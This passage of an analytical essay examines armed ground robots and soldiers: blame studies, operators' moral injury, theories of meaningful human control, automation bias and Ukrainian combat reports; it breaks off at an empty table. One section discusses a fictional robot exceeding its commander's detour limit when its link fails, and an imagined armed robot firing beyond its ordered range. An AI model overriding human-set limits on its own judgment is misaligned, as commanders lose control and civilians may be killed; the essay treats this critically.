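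Participants blamed the human-like teammate with three stars 0.62 points more than the one with a single star, and 0.92 points more on hard missions. On hard missions, they also blamed the one-star teammate less if it looked human than if it looked like a machine. Giving a robot a human-like appearance and a junior rank might therefore make soldiers more forgiving of its mistakes.

This is weak evidence for changing how an army presents its robots. The volunteers didn't see the three-star teammates as more like leaders, so the stars may not have conveyed rank, and Gall and Stanton advise caution about those results. The questions covered only the teammate's share of the blame, which doesn't establish Gall and Stanton's other conclusion, that people accept more of the blame themselves when their teammate is human-like and junior. Someone who blames his teammate less may just think that nobody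 did much wrong.

Gall and Stanton also describe an experiment closer to an operator's situation, in which participants read about a drone strike that would stop a terrorist attack but might kill a child. They blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed an AI system about equally for either choice. If soldiers think the same way, an operator who holds his fire to see whether a man is surrendering may expect harsh criticism if the squad then comes to harm, so keeping a human in control doesn't guarantee restraint.

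### Moral injury at a distance and close by

Remote operators can suffer from what they do, as Brandon Bryant's account of his work on American drones shows. But one person's account can't show how common moral injury is, and the larger studies mostly measure other kinds of distress. In a 2014 survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3% reported symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found in 2013 that American drone pilots had mental health problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft, after adjusting for differences such as age. Distance evidently doesn't protect every operator, but these studies don't suggest that such problems are widespread.

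Post-traumatic stress and moral injury can overlap, but they aren't the same. A soldier who nearly died under shelling may have nightmares without feeling that he did anything wrong, while an operator who was never in danger may be unable to forgive himself for one shot. Pilots have reason to hide mental health problems that could stop them from flying, so the official number of diagnoses may be too low.

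Like a drone crew, the operator of a ground robot may watch a man for several minutes, kill him and then have to look at the body through the camera. But he may also know the squad beside the robot and be within range of enemy fire himself. He could feel worse about a mistake that harmed his friends, or better about a shot that saved them.

The evidence is harder to apply to a soldier standing beside the robot. He didn't fire the gun, but a witness can suffer moral injury too. Suppose the soldier hears the man at the junction shout that he surrenders. The soldier radios the operator, but the gun fires anyway, and he may then have to search the body. He was closer to the death than the operator and had less power to stop it, and studies of drone crews don't cover that combination.

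Research on combat without robots is a partial guide. Shira Maguen and colleagues found in 2010 that American soldiers back from Iraq who reported killing, or being responsible for a killing, had more post-traumatic symptoms than others, even after accounting for their other combat experience. A rifleman might carry less of that burden if someone else fires the robot's weapon, but the difference might be much smaller if he pointed out the target or asked for the robot to fire.

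No published study appears to have measured moral injury in soldiers who worked beside an armed robot. The experiments on felt responsibility cannot replace such a study, because a six-point drop on a questionnaire is weak evidence of how someone will feel years after a real death. Ukrainian units now include both operators of armed robots and infantry who rely on them. Researchers could interview both groups about the same engagements and follow them after the war.

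## Whether a soldier can really control an armed robot in a fight

A soldier can feel responsible for a robot's shot that he had no real chance to prevent, and other people can blame him for it. Neither reaction shows that he controlled the robot. Diplomats and campaigners therefore ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that humans still understand a weapon and influence it enough to be responsible for what it does.

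The term "meaningful human control" includes the word "meaningful" because a human can be present without controlling much. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that people commonly require only that an operator be somewhere "in the kill chain", the series of steps that ends in an attack. An operator who meets this loose requirement may still have very little time, know only what the system shows him and tend to accept whatever it proposes.

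### Tracking and tracing

The main theory of what makes control meaningful comes from two Delft philosophers, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapt to machines two conditions from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of free will. Fischer and Ravizza think a person controls an action if the process that led to it would have responded to a strong reason to do something else, and if that process is the person's own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while a neighbour needs help fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

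**Tracking** means that the weapon responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It must do so in situations that could have happened as well as the one that did, so if children had been at the target, it would have detected them and changed what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did this very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the snow rather than the animal, even when its answers were right.

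**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the weapon understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for it. He needn't be in control when it fires. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but think only the army is responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition.

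A weapon can meet both conditions and still cause terrible harm. Suppose a commander sends a gun into a village because he knows it can't tell villagers from soldiers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that he has meaningful control and is therefore guilty of a deliberate crime.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out a problem for tracking, which is that reasons don't always favour a single action. An operator may have equally good reasons to fire now and to wait, and the theory doesn't settle which the weapon should follow. The theory is also deliberately vague about how well the responsible human must understand the machine. A squad leader can learn how a robot usually behaves and when it tends to fail, but hardly any soldier would meet the tracing condition if it required understanding the inside of a neural network.

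### Both conditions at the road junction

In this theory, the "system" includes the people, their orders and their radios as well as the machine. One way to test tracking at the junction is to change one fact at a time and ask whether the gun would behave differently.

| What changes | Remote-controlled gun | Autonomous gun |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three men raises his hands | The operator can hold his fire if he sees it | The gun holds its fire only if the software recognises a surrender |
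| The men are carrying spades, not rifles | The result depends on the operator's picture and on what the squad tells him | The result depends on what the software has learned |
| A soldier hears a child in the house | He can radio the operator | The gun carries on unless someone can stop it |
| The company commander learns that villagers are coming home tonight | He can order the operator not to fire | He has to change the gun's settings or switch it off in time |

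A semi-autonomous gun resembles the remote-controlled one until the operator marks a target, and then the autonomous one unless he can cancel. In all three cases, a cheap change such as giving the squad a stop switch could improve tracking more than better software, because the soldiers at the junction have information that the robot lacks.

The operator of a remote-controlled gun can meet the tracing condition fairly easily. He has to know, for example, that a warm shape on a thermal image may be a farmer, and he has to accept responsibility for the shot. With an autonomous gun, the company commander is the most obvious person to meet the condition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders understand such weapons well enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, whose list of what a general would have to consider before using one includes whether the weapon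 can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, whether the general's staff could switch it off immediately and how well its operators are trained. A captain at a road junction may have to judge all this in the hour before dark, with a map but without a general's staff.

Kozlovski explains that the tracing condition requires the responsible person to have the right training and a practical way to act on his responsibility. The private with the stop button, in the earlier example of a moral crumple zone, would not meet this condition.

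Roorda, whose argument Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, is more optimistic about commanders and thinks NATO's existing targeting procedures are enough. On this view, officers who follow the procedures will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and officers who don't are plainly to blame. Peter Asaro and others insist that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance and in advance, but reply that a procedure can't guarantee that the officer following it understands the weapon. In 2018, they thought that a robot starting attacks unsupervised on a typical modern battlefield would not be under meaningful human control, but they left open whether later weapons could be under such control in suitable operations.

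An army can also make the robot's task easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't cope with cyclists. At the junction, soldiers could move the family out of the house and close the road before anyone switches on the gun. That would protect the villagers, but it wouldn't help the man who raises his hands.

### Seconds, cameras and jammed links

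*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a matter of degree. An operator who controls a robot well on a training ground may therefore have much less control over it in a fight.

The private with the stop button had two seconds to notice the alert, find the figure, work out what the man was doing and press the button before the supervised gun fired. A video delay of a quarter of a second, the most that the US Army engineer quoted earlier would accept, would use up an eighth of that time. In the Belgian drone experiment, time pressure only slightly reduced participants' sense of responsibility, so the private might not feel how little control he had.

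A robot's camera is often close to the ground. Soldiers in a Dutch study noted that a robot dog sees from a height of about 70 cm, compared with 180 cm for a standing person (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023, *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*). A garden wall a metre high could hide a crouching man from the robot but not from a soldier standing beside the robot. Zooming in narrows the view. A camera with a five-degree field of view shows a strip less than nine metres wide at a distance of 100 metres. Three men walking five metres apart take up ten metres, so the operator couldn't see all of them at once and might be watching the wrong man when one of them raises his hands.

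Jamming the link between operator and robot has different effects depending on the control mode. A remote-controlled gun stops firing, which is safe for the villagers but could be fatal for the squad. With a semi-autonomous gun, the operator may be unable to cancel an attack after he has marked a target. A supervised gun becomes fully autonomous, unless its designers have made it stop when the link fails. A squad leader should find out what a robot does without a link before he accepts it.

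If one operator watches four armed robots in turn for five seconds each, every robot goes unwatched for 15 seconds out of every 20. In that time, a person can walk about 20 metres or surrender without the operator seeing it. The US Army's Wingman project instead gave a single robot more than one operator. That gives much better control, but an army short of soldiers may not be able to spare the people.

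Van Diggelen and colleagues list jamming, the speed of some fights and the number of robots among the reasons why armies want autonomy, but they don't measure any of these pressures. Adding a supervisor may not solve the problem of control, because humans find it hardest to supervise robots in the same conditions where armies most want them to be autonomous.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

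*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly. It can lead an operator to miss something because the machine gave no alert, or to act on an alert that is wrong. At the junction, he might overlook a surrender that the software didn't flag, or shoot a farmer it mislabelled as armed.

Greater accuracy can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator whose robot has made no mistakes for three months has little reason to expect one.

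People also make the opposite mistake, *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is better than their own judgment. Kahn and colleagues count the USS Vincennes as a case of this, and Arkin also uses the ship as an example. Its combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and fired on the plane. A rule to distrust the machine would not have saved the passengers.

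Kahn and colleagues ran an online experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to find out how future officers behave. Each cadet tried to identify a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education and had done the same task earlier.

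The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Officers' training might reduce the bias by teaching them what the technology can't do, but being used to needing fast decisions might increase it. Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training helped, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers, fewer than half of the 529 invited, and people who choose a military academy may differ from others before any training starts.

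This result is encouraging, but a cadet at a computer isn't tired or frightened, and nobody dies if he is wrong. The experiment also gave participants a chance to reconsider, which an operator with two seconds to decide doesn't have.

An operator may accept every recommendation because his orders tell him to, not because he is biased. In Gaza, Israel has used a system called Lavender to suggest people as targets. Early reports said officers had only seconds to review each suggestion. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected how much uncertainty human commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before officers saw any names.

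### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work for the Dutch research organisation TNO, distinguish *prior control*, in which a human sets limits before a difficult moment arrives, from *real-time control*, in which he decides during it. Prior control gives him more time to think, while real-time control lets him decide with more knowledge of the situation. The TNO researchers expect that in the best designs, humans will settle as much as possible beforehand but still be able to make last-minute changes.

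The researchers tried these ideas out with eight soldiers in a virtual-reality laboratory. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a mission in an invented country called Maresland, where an explosion had damaged a block of flats. In the scenario, teams of three soldiers and five robot dogs searched for victims or secretly gathered information about possible attackers. The researchers planned situations in which the robot was out of sight, searched a house partly by itself or lost its network connection. The robot carried no weapon because the Dutch defence ministry didn't envisage arming such robots.

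Several participants said meaningful human control was important but shouldn't add to their workload by making them approve many of the robot's actions. Van Diggelen and colleagues responded by making a lower communication load a requirement for the next design, and suggested prior control as one way to achieve it. For example, a soldier who has already told the robot which rooms it may enter doesn't have to approve each entry.

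The participants seem to have wanted fewer questions and more information. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they couldn't tell what it was doing, and they found it hard to be sure that a robot in view was not an enemy one. At the junction, a display showing where the gun is pointing could replace requests for permission each time the turret moves.

A week later, the soldiers returned for a workshop where they reviewed the mission and named the values at stake. They wanted the robots to help while people remained responsible. One said that care should always come before speed. Another said that if his side had wanted to avoid all risk to its own troops, it might as well have stayed at home. They expected trust to grow slowly with training and experience, and to disappear quickly after a failure. They also warned that missions rarely go according to plan. This is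 a problem for prior control, because the soldier setting the limits has to guess what will happen.

A study of eight people can reveal problems that designers have missed, but it can't show how common those problems are. This one also didn't compare limits set beforehand with constant approvals, so it can't show that such limits give better control. It is still plausible that they do, because a soldier who has to approve 50 harmless movements may then approve a shot without looking.

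It is harder to say how specific the limits must be. Van Diggelen and colleagues think that a guided torpedo only carries out a moral decision that humans made at launch. They are less sure about a mine programmed to explode when it recognises the sound of a certain ship, or an uncrewed boat told to attack any contact that it classifies as a threat. The Pentagon's directive similarly distinguishes specific targets from general classes of target. Van Diggelen and colleagues also suggest that armies might allow armed ground robots on open battlefields but ban them in towns, where civilians are more likely to be. The junction would be a doubtful place for an armed robot because there is a house behind it.

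### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Australian researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that armies should give up meaningful human control as a general standard for military robots. They define such control as a human's "direct oversight and intervention over a system's actions". They object that the enemy can jam the constant link this requires, and that waiting for a human wastes the machine's speed. They also think it conflicts with how armies command people. Under *mission command*, which has roots in the Prussian army, a commander explains the purpose of a mission, the result he wants and the risks he will accept, and his subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues want robots to work in a similar way, within limits that the army has tested and certified.

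They illustrate the idea with a fictional story about an unarmed robot carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The robot offers its commander three routes. He chooses one partly hidden by trees, tells it to put concealment before speed, and asks it to contact him if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The robot asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted above all to save the soldier's life. The commander later approves the decision, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

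It is a good argument for giving ambulances some discretion. In the Delft theory's terms, the robot tracked the commander's deeper reason when his exact instruction no longer served it. But an armed robot that behaved the same way could be terrifying. Suppose the company commander has restricted the gun to 200 metres of road, the link fails, and the robot fires beyond the limit because it calculates that he would want the squad protected. If it kills a villager, his approval or disapproval afterwards cannot undo the death.

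Defenders of meaningful human command could answer that some limits should be absolute. For example, an army might let a robot choose its route but never its arc of fire. Such a rule would be sensible and fits their demand for firm boundaries, but it would also remove much of the freedom they want to give the machine.

Hepworth and colleagues also deny that autonomous weapons create a gap in accountability, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use. Sparrow could accept that the chain exists and still ask whether anyone in it deserves blame for a particular death. Mission command works among humans partly because a lieutenant who abuses his freedom can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, usually a principle of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. An officer who gives a robot freedom to act therefore has to know its limits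 better than he would need to know a trusted lieutenant's.

### Measuring the human's share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure how much a human contributes to an outcome, based on how well someone could predict that outcome knowing only what the machine had done. The human contributes nothing if the machine's advice always determines whether the gun fires, and decides everything if the advice doesn't help predict whether it fires.

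For a gun whose software labels targets while an operator chooses whether to fire, the formula is:

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Y* is the machine's advice, and *Z* is the outcome, either fire or hold. *H* is *entropy*, a standard measure of uncertainty, expressed in bits. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the advice, and *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the advice is known. In the general version of the formula, *Y* covers everything the machine senses and concludes as well as the action it selects.

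Suppose the robot advises firing in half of all cases and holding in the other half, and the operator follows its advice 95% of the time, whichever it is. Fire and hold are then equally likely, so *H*(*Z*) is exactly one bit. The remaining uncertainty is:

*H*(*Z* | *Y*) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29

His share is therefore about 0.29. Under the same assumptions, other operators would score as follows:

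| How often the operator follows the robot | His share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

Douer and Meyer then calculated what a perfectly rational operator would do if he knew exactly how reliable the machine was. His share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other things, and rises as he gets better at it himself. In their main example, it drops below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human. If the software is much better than the operator, he should usually follow it, so a low share isn't necessarily a sign of laziness or automation bias. Forcing him to overrule the software more often could then kill more villagers.

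A large difference in values, by contrast, increases the human's share. In one example, the machine is three times as sensitive as the human. The human's share is below 10% if both weigh the possible mistakes similarly, but rises to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds for firing differ more than tenfold. An operator who thinks the designers cared too little about killing civilians has good reason to rely less on their machine.

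Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop may give him very little influence. He has significant influence only if he contributes something the machine lacks, such as an independent source of information. The soldier at the junction who hears a man shouting that he surrenders can contribute such information if he reaches the operator in time.

The model leaves out time, which makes it less useful for a fight. It gives the same score to an operator who must approve each shot and to one who only has to stop the wrong ones. If the operator is looking away, the gun fires unless it needs approval for each shot.

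A deeper flaw is that operators score higher for acting independently of the machine, whatever their reason. An operator who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets the highest possible score, 1, because the robot's advice no longer helps predict whether the gun will fire. Yet he fails the tracking test for meaningful control, since neither the coin nor the gun responds to raised hands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who knowingly decides an important matter with a coin still has to answer for the result, so this operator would deserve all of the blame even though he exercised no judgment.

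The formula can also be unfair to a careful operator. One who studies every figure for himself and agrees with a very accurate robot 99% of the time scores 0.08, the same as a bored colleague who presses the button without looking and occasionally misses it. An operator who always does the opposite of what the robot advises scores 0, because his choices are perfectly predictable. To tell these operators apart, an army would need to record what each of them could see, how long he looked and whether he was right when he overruled the robot.

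## What armed robots have done for soldiers in combat so far

Nearly all the public evidence about armed ground robots in combat comes from Ukraine. Most of it comes from the units that use the robots, the company that makes them or a president who hopes to export them. In every account that describes the controls, a human operated the robot remotely.

### The surrender of July 2025

On 9 July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its ground robots. In *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, published the same day, Hubina (2025) described this as the first surrender of its kind.

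These robots carried mines instead of guns. According to Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, an aerial drone and a robot with three anti-tank mines hit the entrance to a Russian dugout, and the men inside surrendered as another robot approached. Deccan Herald adds that the Ukrainian army had already lost soldiers trying to storm this trench. In its version, the aerial drone dropped a bomb, one remote-controlled robot drove in and blew itself up, and the others stayed back and observed. Someone then raised a cardboard sign above the trench that read "We want to surrender", and two Russians came out and walked to the Ukrainian lines. The brigade's post, quoted in Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won't* (2026), says aerial drones led them there.

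Accounts put each robot's load at either 30 kg or about 22 kg of TNT, probably because the higher figure is the weight of the whole mine and the lower figure is the weight of the explosive alone. Video supports the surrender, but the claims that no Ukrainian was hurt and that nothing like it had happened before come only from the brigade.

Even so, this is the clearest example of a robot sparing infantry a dangerous task, because soldiers had already died attempting it. Mykola Zinkevych, the junior lieutenant in command, told reporters it was "better to throw in metal than people". He used to storm trenches himself.

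When President Zelensky announced in April 2026 that robots and drones alone had captured a position, he didn't say when or where. Defense One took him to mean the July 2025 raid, while 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggested he meant an attack that December. The July raid fits better, because Zelensky mentioned a surrender and nobody reported one in the December attack.

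### Six weeks at a crossroads

The Droid TW 12.7 that helped hold the front line for about 45 days took the place of an infantry team at a contested crossroads. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that it drove forward each day to watch for Russians and fire on them, then withdrew under cover each evening. Drones, mines or nearby soldiers presumably guarded the crossroads at night. According to other reports, the robot returned for maintenance every two days. The two accounts are compatible if it usually spent the night close to the crossroads.

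The "single robot" in the headlines was the forward part of a larger team. Its operators belonged to NC13, the company Makar commands in the 3rd Assault Brigade. They worked from a secure shelter, according to ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes how drones kept constant watch overhead and sent the operators target data.

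Sources disagree about when the mission happened. Washington Technology dates it to the summer of 2025. A repost of Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off Russians* gives December, but Euromaidan Press had already reported the 45 days on 20 November. The army released its video in December, which may explain the later date.

The details come from an interview Makar gave to DevDroid, the robot's maker, and from the 3rd Army Corps, which claims the robot stopped every attempted breakthrough. No independent count of the Russian attacks appears to be public. The video shows a robot firing, but not whether the Russians would have taken the crossroads without it. For six weeks, the robot probably did keep a few soldiers away from a place under regular fire.

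### Khartiia's assaults

In December 2025 Khartiia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, attacked a Russian position north of Kharkiv with 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. 404 Media cites the Wall Street Journal for this account, whose reporters watched footage that Ukraine had supplied. Russian drones dived at the robots, and one robot narrowly escaped destruction and fired its machine gun at the Russian line.

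The Ukrainians took the position, and a brigade spokesperson said the soldiers who went in to secure it found Russian corpses. The robots had spared those soldiers the assault, but they still had to enter a place where a survivor or a booby trap could have killed them. 404 Media doesn't identify who fired the machine gun, though Khartiia carried out its next well-documented raid by remote control.

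That raid took place in late February 2026. Russian troops were using a thick-walled school in Kupiansk to store ammunition and launch drones, and had covered its windows with nets to keep Ukrainian drones out. Deccan Herald reports that Khartiia sent its robots at night in a snowstorm, which hid them from Russian drones. The operators sat in a city far from the front. One robot fired rockets to drive the Russians from the windows, then two others exploded in or near the building. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach, who planned the attack, said the school collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside.

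One Russian crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him. Whether the killing was lawful depends on whether he was hors de combat, which is unclear from Kopach's account. An operator may struggle to tell through a drone's camera in a snowstorm, and no Ukrainian soldier was close enough to look.

### The surrender near Lyman

Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a robot armed with a machine gun near Lyman in January 2026. The evidence is a video and statement that DevDroid released on 27 January, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026). In the video, men in white camouflage leave a badly damaged building and approach the robot one by one with their hands raised. They take off their equipment and lie down beside it. Futurism's *Sir Render* notes that an aerial drone also seems to be watching them.

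The robot was a Droid TW-7.62, which has a lighter gun than the version used at the crossroads. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls it autonomous, but Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* describes it as remotely operated and attributes the mission to the 3rd Assault Brigade. The confusion probably arose because the Droid's software can pick out people for the operator.

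The Lowy Institute calls the surrender near Lyman probably the first recorded surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle, although the same brigade had claimed a first six months earlier, in July 2025. Both claims can be defended if the later one is limited to surrenders made directly to a robot with a gun, as happened near Lyman. In the July case, the robots were mobile bombs, and aerial drones escorted the prisoners.

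This event is easy to confuse with another that month. On 5 January, Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reported that Ukraine's security service had used a Droid TW 12.7 to carry a prisoner to the rear. Ukrainian forces had already captured him, so he didn't surrender to the robot.

### Larger assaults in 2026

Later attacks used more robots and sent them farther. Noone reports that north of Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two robots armed with heavy machine guns to kill a squad of five Russians who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. The Russians had expected to hear nearby infantry before any counterattack. In July 2026, Ukraine dropped a machine-gun robot onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-held land on the Black Sea, but the outcome of that raid is unclear.

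Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian offensive in the Donbas that autumn, combined the same methods on a larger scale. The corps commander, Andriy Biletskyi, claimed that his forces had airdropped robots with heavy guns more than 10 km behind the Russian lines. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that operators controlled them from command centres deep in Ukrainian territory. *28 robots for an assault?* (Defence24, 2026) reports that NC13 also used robots with paired grenade launchers. These robots fired at Russian positions, then drove in and exploded.

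Ukraine credits Vivaldi with the capture of more than 250 prisoners. CNN couldn't verify this, though Russian military bloggers complained that command failures and supply shortages had led to surrenders. Robots may be only partly responsible, because the prisoners in the Ukrainian video describe eating bark and drinking from puddles, and human soldiers are guarding them.

The largest reported assault is the least certain. Russian channels claim that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near Lyman in late October and that Russian drones defeated the attack. By their count, 18 robots carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosive charges. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that the Russian drones won. Defence24 is more cautious, because the Ukrainian command hadn't confirmed the action by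 6 November and it was unclear whether infantry took part. If the Russian version is right, Ukraine lost 28 machines in an attack that might otherwise have killed dozens of men, though it's possible that no commander would have sent men on it.

### How small a part fighting plays

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs.

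Reports sometimes wrongly present these totals as counts of attacks. Deccan Herald reports that robots armed with explosives, machine guns or other weapons carried out more than 9,000 missions in March 2026. That is more than the number of missions of all kinds in January, so the figure is probably a total for all missions. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) says the October total covers only supply and evacuation, while UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* includes combat in the August count. There doesn't seem to be a reliable public count of armed missions.

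The totals are also a poor guide to how often robots fail. Units log successful missions and earn points they can spend on equipment. One Ukrainian officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five, because of Russian drones and rough ground. A soldier carrying the same ammunition would often have survived the trip, so Zelensky overstated the benefit when he counted each of 22,000 missions as a life saved. Soldiers cited by UA.News say robots carry out at most 0.3% of medical evacuations, so the many videos of robot rescues make them seem more common than they are.

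*Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, predicts that robots will help infantry mainly with support tasks for the foreseeable future. Its main reasons are physical. Soldiers can climb, jump and wade through ground that stops wheels and tracks. Jamming, bad weather or a hill can break a radio link. A fibre-optic link is immune to jamming, but the cable limits the robot's range and a blast can cut it. Greater autonomy would reduce the need for a link, but driving autonomously across a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. Putting that computing power on the robot makes the robot more expensive, and putting it elsewhere requires a link again.

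The technology has progressed since RAND published this in April. In November, UA.News reported that a Ukrainian robot had driven nearly 20 km along a planned route without an operator's help. Soldiers had first used a laser scanner to make a three-dimensional model of the route. Nothing in the report suggests that the robot chose targets.

### New work for the soldiers who stay

An armed robot can spare soldiers the danger of manning a gun, but other soldiers have to keep it working. Deccan Herald reports that most armed robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them. After robots clear a trench, soldiers must come forward to hold it, or at least to change the batteries. Somebody also has to reload the gun, free robots stuck in mud and decide whether a damaged one is worth fetching. If this means two trips under fire every day, the robot may reduce the risk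 to soldiers by less than it appears to.

Maintaining the link between a robot and its operator also takes people. Starlink terminals have made the robots more reliable, but the Lowy Institute notes that crews still need backup radios and airborne relays. John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Defense One that a ground robot needs its operator's constant attention and that the operator must stay in frequent contact with the drone crews overhead. RAND doubts that remote control greatly reduces the number of people an army needs, but the operator survives if the enemy destroys the robot.

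Biletskyi is more optimistic, arguing that units using robots well could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer. These are a commander's forecasts, and robots have so far mostly carried supplies. The trenches may also have to change. Tonya Levchuk of the Liberty Ukraine Foundation told the Lowy Institute that they will need to be wider, smoother and better covered, which means more digging.

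The Ukrainian record is much less informative about friendly fire because, in most of these cases, the robots fought where there were no Ukrainian soldiers to hit. The danger grows when soldiers come forward to service the gun or occupy a captured trench. The operator must then be able to recognize them on his screen, and they need to know that he has made the weapon safe.

The enemy may also capture a robot that loses its link, along with its heavy machine gun, satellite terminal and perhaps recordings of how the unit fights. NC13 blows up its robots inside Russian fortifications, which leaves less to capture, but a unit that wants its robot back may have to send soldiers to get it.

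Jamming could affect many robots at once. Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals in February 2026, which gave Ukraine an advantage. Russia is now working with China on cheaper ways to block the service, according to Noone. If the two countries succeed, soldiers relying on a robot's gun could lose it in the middle of an attack.

### How soldiers surrender to a robot

Surrendering to a robot usually involves an aerial drone as well. The Ukrainian news site OBOZ.UA relays the army's account of a case in October 2026, which went as follows:

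1. Operators from the 159th Mechanised Brigade found where two Russian soldiers were hiding.
2. They sent a ground robot with a machine gun and a drone with a loudspeaker.
3. The drone broadcast an offer to let the Russians lay down their weapons.
4. The two men came out with their hands raised and followed further orders from the loudspeaker.
5. The operators checked that they obeyed while the robot covered the area.
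6. Soldiers from an artillery unit took charge of the prisoners.

Since 2022, Ukraine has prepared Russian soldiers to surrender to drones through a programme called "I Want to Live". Its video tells them to make eye contact with the drone, put down their weapons and raise their hands, according to The Daily Beast's *Putin Humiliated as His Troops Find a New Way to Surrender*. Some soldiers have arranged the time of their surrender by text message. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* reports the Ukrainian defence minister's count of more than 100 Russians who surrendered to unmanned systems in the winter of 2025–26. That figure includes surrenders to aerial drones, so it doesn't measure how many people surrendered to ground robots.

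The men near Lyman probably took off their equipment before lying down because a robot couldn't search them. Orders from a loudspeaker are also a problem, because a man who doesn't follow them may be hostile or just deaf from an explosion.

Soldiers who surrender can be killed on the way to captivity. In January 2026, four Russians left a dugout and followed orders from a Ukrainian drone's loudspeaker, but a Russian drone struck them on the way and only two survived, according to ArmyInform's *Our drone took prisoners* (2026). In October, a Russian drone wounded another man who was trying to surrender, and Ukrainian soldiers sent a ground robot to carry him out, according to UA.News' *Soldiers from the 42nd Mechanized Brigade evacuated a wounded invader*. Both accounts come from the Ukrainian side, which benefits from portraying Russia as killing its own men.

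The Third Geneva Convention requires captors to move prisoners out of danger as soon as possible. When soldiers leave a dugout to surrender to a robot, its operators therefore have to find them a reasonably safe route and somebody to meet them. The convention also protects prisoners from public curiosity, so the unit should hide their faces before publishing the video.

### Armies test robots beside soldiers

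The American army has tried putting armed robots and soldiers in the same formation, which seldom happens in the Ukrainian cases. A human kept control of the weapon in each of these trials, although reports often call the robots autonomous.

| Trial | Weapon | Movement | Who controlled the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
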